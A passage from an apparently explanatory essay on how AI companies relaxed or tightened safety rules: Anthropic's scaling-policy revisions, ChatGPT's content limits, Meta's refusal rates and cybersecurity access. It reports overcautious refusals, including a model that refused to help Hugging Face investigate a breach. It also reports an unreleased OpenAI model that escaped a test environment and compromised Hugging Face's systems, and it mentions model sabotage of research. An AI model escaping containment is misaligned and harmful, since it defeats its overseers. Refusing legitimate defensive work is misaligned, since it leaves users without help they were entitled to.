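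Another approach gives people the model's results without letting them direct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. Customers get a list of flaws and suggested fixes, which a person has to approve, but they cannot ask the model to write an attack. This does not help security teams that need the model for other tasks.

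### The cost to defenders

Security professionals had complained that the blocks hurt defenders of computer systems more than attackers. Bianco (2026) made this case in *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group. Attackers can use openly available models with far fewer restrictions, while a defender whose model refuses to analyse malicious software has to do the work by hand during an attack.

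Bianco's main example is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems. When the company tried to investigate with its usual cloud-based model, the model refused. Hugging Face lost time switching to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. Bianco does not name the model that refused, so the case is not evidence about Fable 5 in particular. It shows that a user can avoid a constraint by switching to a product without it, and the first developer can then no longer monitor what that user does.

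Bianco advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready. The argument for fewer restrictions depends on how much the alternatives can do. Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks similarly compares what a jailbreak provides with the tools people already have. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before any other tool could find it would be severe. The same output would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

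By that reasoning, Anthropic can allow more answers as open models improve. This would count as loosening because the classifier would be no better at distinguishing attackers from defenders, but the extra answers would add little danger. The argument does not apply to abilities that only the strongest models have, such as Mythos 5.1's ability to exploit the Firefox flaws. Anthropic has relied on verification for those.

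Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, keeps strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through the two verification programmes, which Anthropic had recently expanded. Security teams outside the original group of partners gained this route to Mythos up to five months after Fable 5's launch.

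## Other rules that AI companies relaxed or tightened

Fable 5's classifiers check one request at a time. AI companies also set broader rules for themselves about what a chatbot may discuss and which safeguards must be ready before they train or release a stronger model. They can usually change these rules without anyone else's consent.

### ChatGPT's mental-health limits

OpenAI had placed limits on ChatGPT because of concerns about users' mental health, but in October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would relax them. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025) quotes Altman as saying that the limits had made the chatbot "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". Users had also complained that the chatbot had lost its charm. According to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025),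 ChatGPT would get more personality and answer some previously blocked requests. From about December, it would also write erotica for adults who had verified their age.

Altman was describing a problem of false positives, in which OpenAI had restricted everyone to protect a minority of users. He said OpenAI could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" because it had mitigated the serious problems and had new tools, but the announcement gave no figures.

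Checking ages makes a rule about erotica more precise by separating adults from minors. But it does not identify adults at risk of a mental-health crisis, who were the reason for the original limits. Age checks also make mistakes, and one that wrongly passes 5% of minors would let through 500,000 out of every 10 million.

Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, pointed out that rivals including Elon Musk's xAI already offered more sexually explicit chatbots. 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* linked the plan to OpenAI's financial losses and noted that the plan followed accusations that ChatGPT had caused teenagers and adults to harm themselves.

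OpenAI delayed the adult mode twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI said it was refocusing on other products, according to TechSpot, and that it wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). OpenAI had therefore announced the feature, with a launch date two months away, before doing research that it later considered necessary. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and the old limits on erotica still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

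The need for money may explain why the company announced the feature, but it doesn't easily explain why it backed down, since investors were among those who objected. They may have thought a scandal would cost more than the feature would earn.

OpenAI has since tightened its rules for younger users. In August 2026 it began introducing a stricter mode for teenagers and said it would try to enrol all young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). By October, the nonprofit Common Sense Media had tested the mode and found that its guardrails did not work as promised (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

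### Fewer refusals at Meta

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it presented fewer refusals as an improvement and as part of removing political bias. It said the model refused under 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. Refusing to discuss a political controversy rarely prevents much harm, so loosening this constraint may have added little risk. But a lower refusal rate doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or fair.

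In August 2025, Reuters reported that Mark Zuckerberg had scolded Meta managers for being too cautious with the company's companion chatbots and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring, according to people familiar with the matter. Reuters also obtained internal guidelines that allowed the chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Later that month, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or have romantic conversations with teenagers. Without the Reuters report, outsiders might never have known about the original rule.

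### Early changes to Anthropic's release policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. It listed dangerous abilities that a model might acquire and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic originally committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, according to PC Gamer.

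The first version of the policy required Anthropic to test its models every three months. The tests had to leave a sixfold safety buffer in *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) before a model became dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the buffer (Anthropic 2026). The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months and replaced the buffer with informal estimates.

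Anthropic argued that the three-month schedule had made teams prioritise frequent testing over thorough testing, and that nobody could yet calculate a precise buffer. It also said that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or be "overly conservative relative to the actual threshold of concern". These reasons are sensible, and a three-day delay probably did no harm. Anthropic also published its failures, which many organisations don't do. But it changed the limit after failing to meet it, as NASA did in Vaughan's account.

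### A narrower security standard eight days before a launch

If someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, they can run it without any of the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's third level of safeguards, ASL-3, therefore includes a standard for protecting the weights. Until May 2025, the only insiders it did not require protection against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, Anthropic also excluded all other state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", a term that covers employees with access to systems that process the weights. On 22 May, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

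Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the company's reasons for the change. The standard was meant to stop large numbers of people from getting help with weapons, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Anthropic also said few employees could steal the weights. The standard covered models that could automate some AI research as well, but with those Anthropic was worried about sabotage by the model itself, which does not require theft.

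If this reasoning is right, Anthropic removed a protection that did little to reduce the risks the standard was meant to address. But the argument has gaps. A model stolen for commercial reasons could still spread to people who want weapons. A criminal group could also take over an honest employee's account, so a company that isn't protected against its own employees may not be well protected against outsiders. Anthropic did not say how many employees the exclusion covered or offer any new measurement of the risk.

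The timing suggests that Anthropic could not meet the old standard, or did not want to keep making the sacrifices needed to meet it. Anthropic has not confirmed this, and temporary measures could have kept it compliant until the change. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, describes confusion inside the company in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that some people thought ASL-3 required Anthropic to stop even sophisticated technical employees from stealing the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available.

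Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 at launch before it was sure that the model needed it, and described this as erring "on the side of caution". It also narrowed the ASL-3 standard that month.

### Dropping the commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The company remained committed to its existing ASL-3 protections regardless of what rivals do. It recommended stronger measures, such as security against theft by governments, for the whole industry, but would not promise to follow them alone.

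Under the new policy, Anthropic commits to delaying development and release in two situations. If it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will wait until it can match those measures. Otherwise it does not promise to wait. The policy also commits it to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports, and to making a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost.

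The old commitment also had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards than the old one did, and requires stronger ones only if rivals adopt them or Anthropic is clearly ahead.

In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot. Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

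Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says it was instead mostly about fixing design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation had been clear for some time. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required protections by then without slowing down drastically, perhaps by pausing for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been very damaging to the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

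He describes a kind of pressure that is easy to miss. A company can avoid a burdensome limit without changing it by judging that the limit does not yet apply, so outsiders see an unchanged rule and a reassuring test result.

Anthropic had made one such judgement on 10 February, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully do the work of one of its entry-level researchers. It said that confidently ruling out that ability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had crossed this threshold, the old policy would have required a detailed argument that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway. Two weeks later, the new policy removed both the threshold and the requirement.

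Karnofsky also gives evidence that strict rules can lead to better safeguards. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the old policy, and says researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers largely because of it. Jailbreak resistance was difficult but achievable. The next level of security looked out of reach, so it didn't motivate people in the same way, and they put pressure on the rule and on decisions about when it applied.

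### The case against the change

Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have damaged its reputation even if it could have used the exception. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, which can much more easily ignore a report that describes a high risk and then justifies the release. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without publishing more about their risks in return.

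They still came to view the new policy more favourably than they had at first. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that the new policy lowered no existing safeguard.

Much of the disagreement is about how useful a promise is if the company will probably break it. Karnofsky thinks such a promise distorts the company's judgement every day until the company breaks it. Critics could reply that a promise can make the right decision more likely without guaranteeing it, and that Anthropic could have fixed the distorted judgement by letting outsiders decide when a model had crossed a threshold. The new policy requires outside review of risk reports only in narrow circumstances.

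### What happened after February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The May revision, two weeks before the launch of Fable 5, changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The February version covered models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert support. The revised wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), covers models that could substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. This loosened the threshold by requiring the model to provide more help, but the revision also tightened it by lowering the level of harm required, from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable with it.

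Anthropic said it changed the threshold to follow "the threat model of concern" more closely. It then judged that Fable 5 was below the new threshold, but nothing published shows whether the model would have crossed the February version. Crossing that version would have required protections for a wider range of uses, but not a pause, and Fable 5 launched with very broad biology blocks anyway.

The threshold for automated AI research also changed. From July, Anthropic could meet it by observing or expecting AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling that rate means 81-fold growth. In a filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had judged, in a system card dated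 one day earlier, that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold by itself.

This somewhat supports Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would find it easier to be candid once crossing a threshold no longer meant a pause. But it is only one case, and Anthropic may have had legal reasons to be candid with investors.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause so that safety and security could keep up. The announcement concerned releases, whereas the old commitment had also covered training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic was willing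 to do so in November, but its policy no longer set conditions that it had to meet before resuming.

Anthropic has also met some of the non-binding goals that replaced its old commitments. One was to build an automated system that could match or beat everyone in its bug bounty programme at finding jailbreaks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

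### OpenAI's exception for a rival's release

OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. It also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

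These conditions prevent OpenAI from using a rival's release as an excuse to drop its safeguards completely. But if several companies promise only to stay slightly stricter than the least careful company, that company sets the standard for all of them. Each could truthfully say that its own release added little to the existing danger, while the total danger kept growing.

### What the timing suggests

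The table compares the main decisions to loosen a rule.

| Decision | Was the rule starting to cost the company something? | Evidence that the change was safe | Had a rival moved first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's longer testing interval, October 2024 | Yes, it had missed a deadline | An argument that slower tests would be better | No rival cited |
| Meta's fewer political refusals, April 2025 | Unclear | Lower refusal rates, which do not measure harm | Unclear |
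| Anthropic's narrower security standard, May 2025 | Probably, eight days before a launch | An argument about likely threats | No rival cited |
| ChatGPT's relaxed limits, October 2025 | Yes, users had complained | New tools, but no figures in the announcement | Yes, on sexual content |
| Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause, February 2026 | Soon, by Karnofsky's account | None, because the argument was that pausing alone would not make the world safer | Competition in general, but no particular release |

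Companies usually changed these rules when the rules had started to put them at a disadvantage or soon would. None published a measurement showing that the looser rule was as safe as the old one. The timing also has an innocent explanation, because people often find a rule's flaws only when they have to apply it. A company that found a flaw in a rule just before a launch and fixed it by making the rule stricter would be better evidence for this explanation.

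The stated reasons may also be incomplete. Anthropic's statements to the press emphasised competition, while Karnofsky emphasised flaws in the policy. Both explanations may be sincere, but they lead to different predictions. Effective regulation of rivals should bring the commitment back if competition was the main cause, but not if the old requirements were unachievable.

Anthropic appears so often in the table partly because it publishes old versions of its policy. Even so, some changes are easy to miss. Anthropic originally promised to define the fourth level of safeguards before it had a model that needed the third. It dropped that promise in March 2025, but the summary on its website mentioned only the commitment that replaced it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out the change after Opus 4 launched, and later added that a marked-up copy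 linked from the same page did discuss it.

Changes to the limits on what chatbots may say leave even fewer traces, because a company can make them by retraining a model or editing its hidden instructions. Outsiders can detect such changes by sending the same prompts to successive versions, as Cui and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. This works only if the old version is still available or someone tested it at the time.
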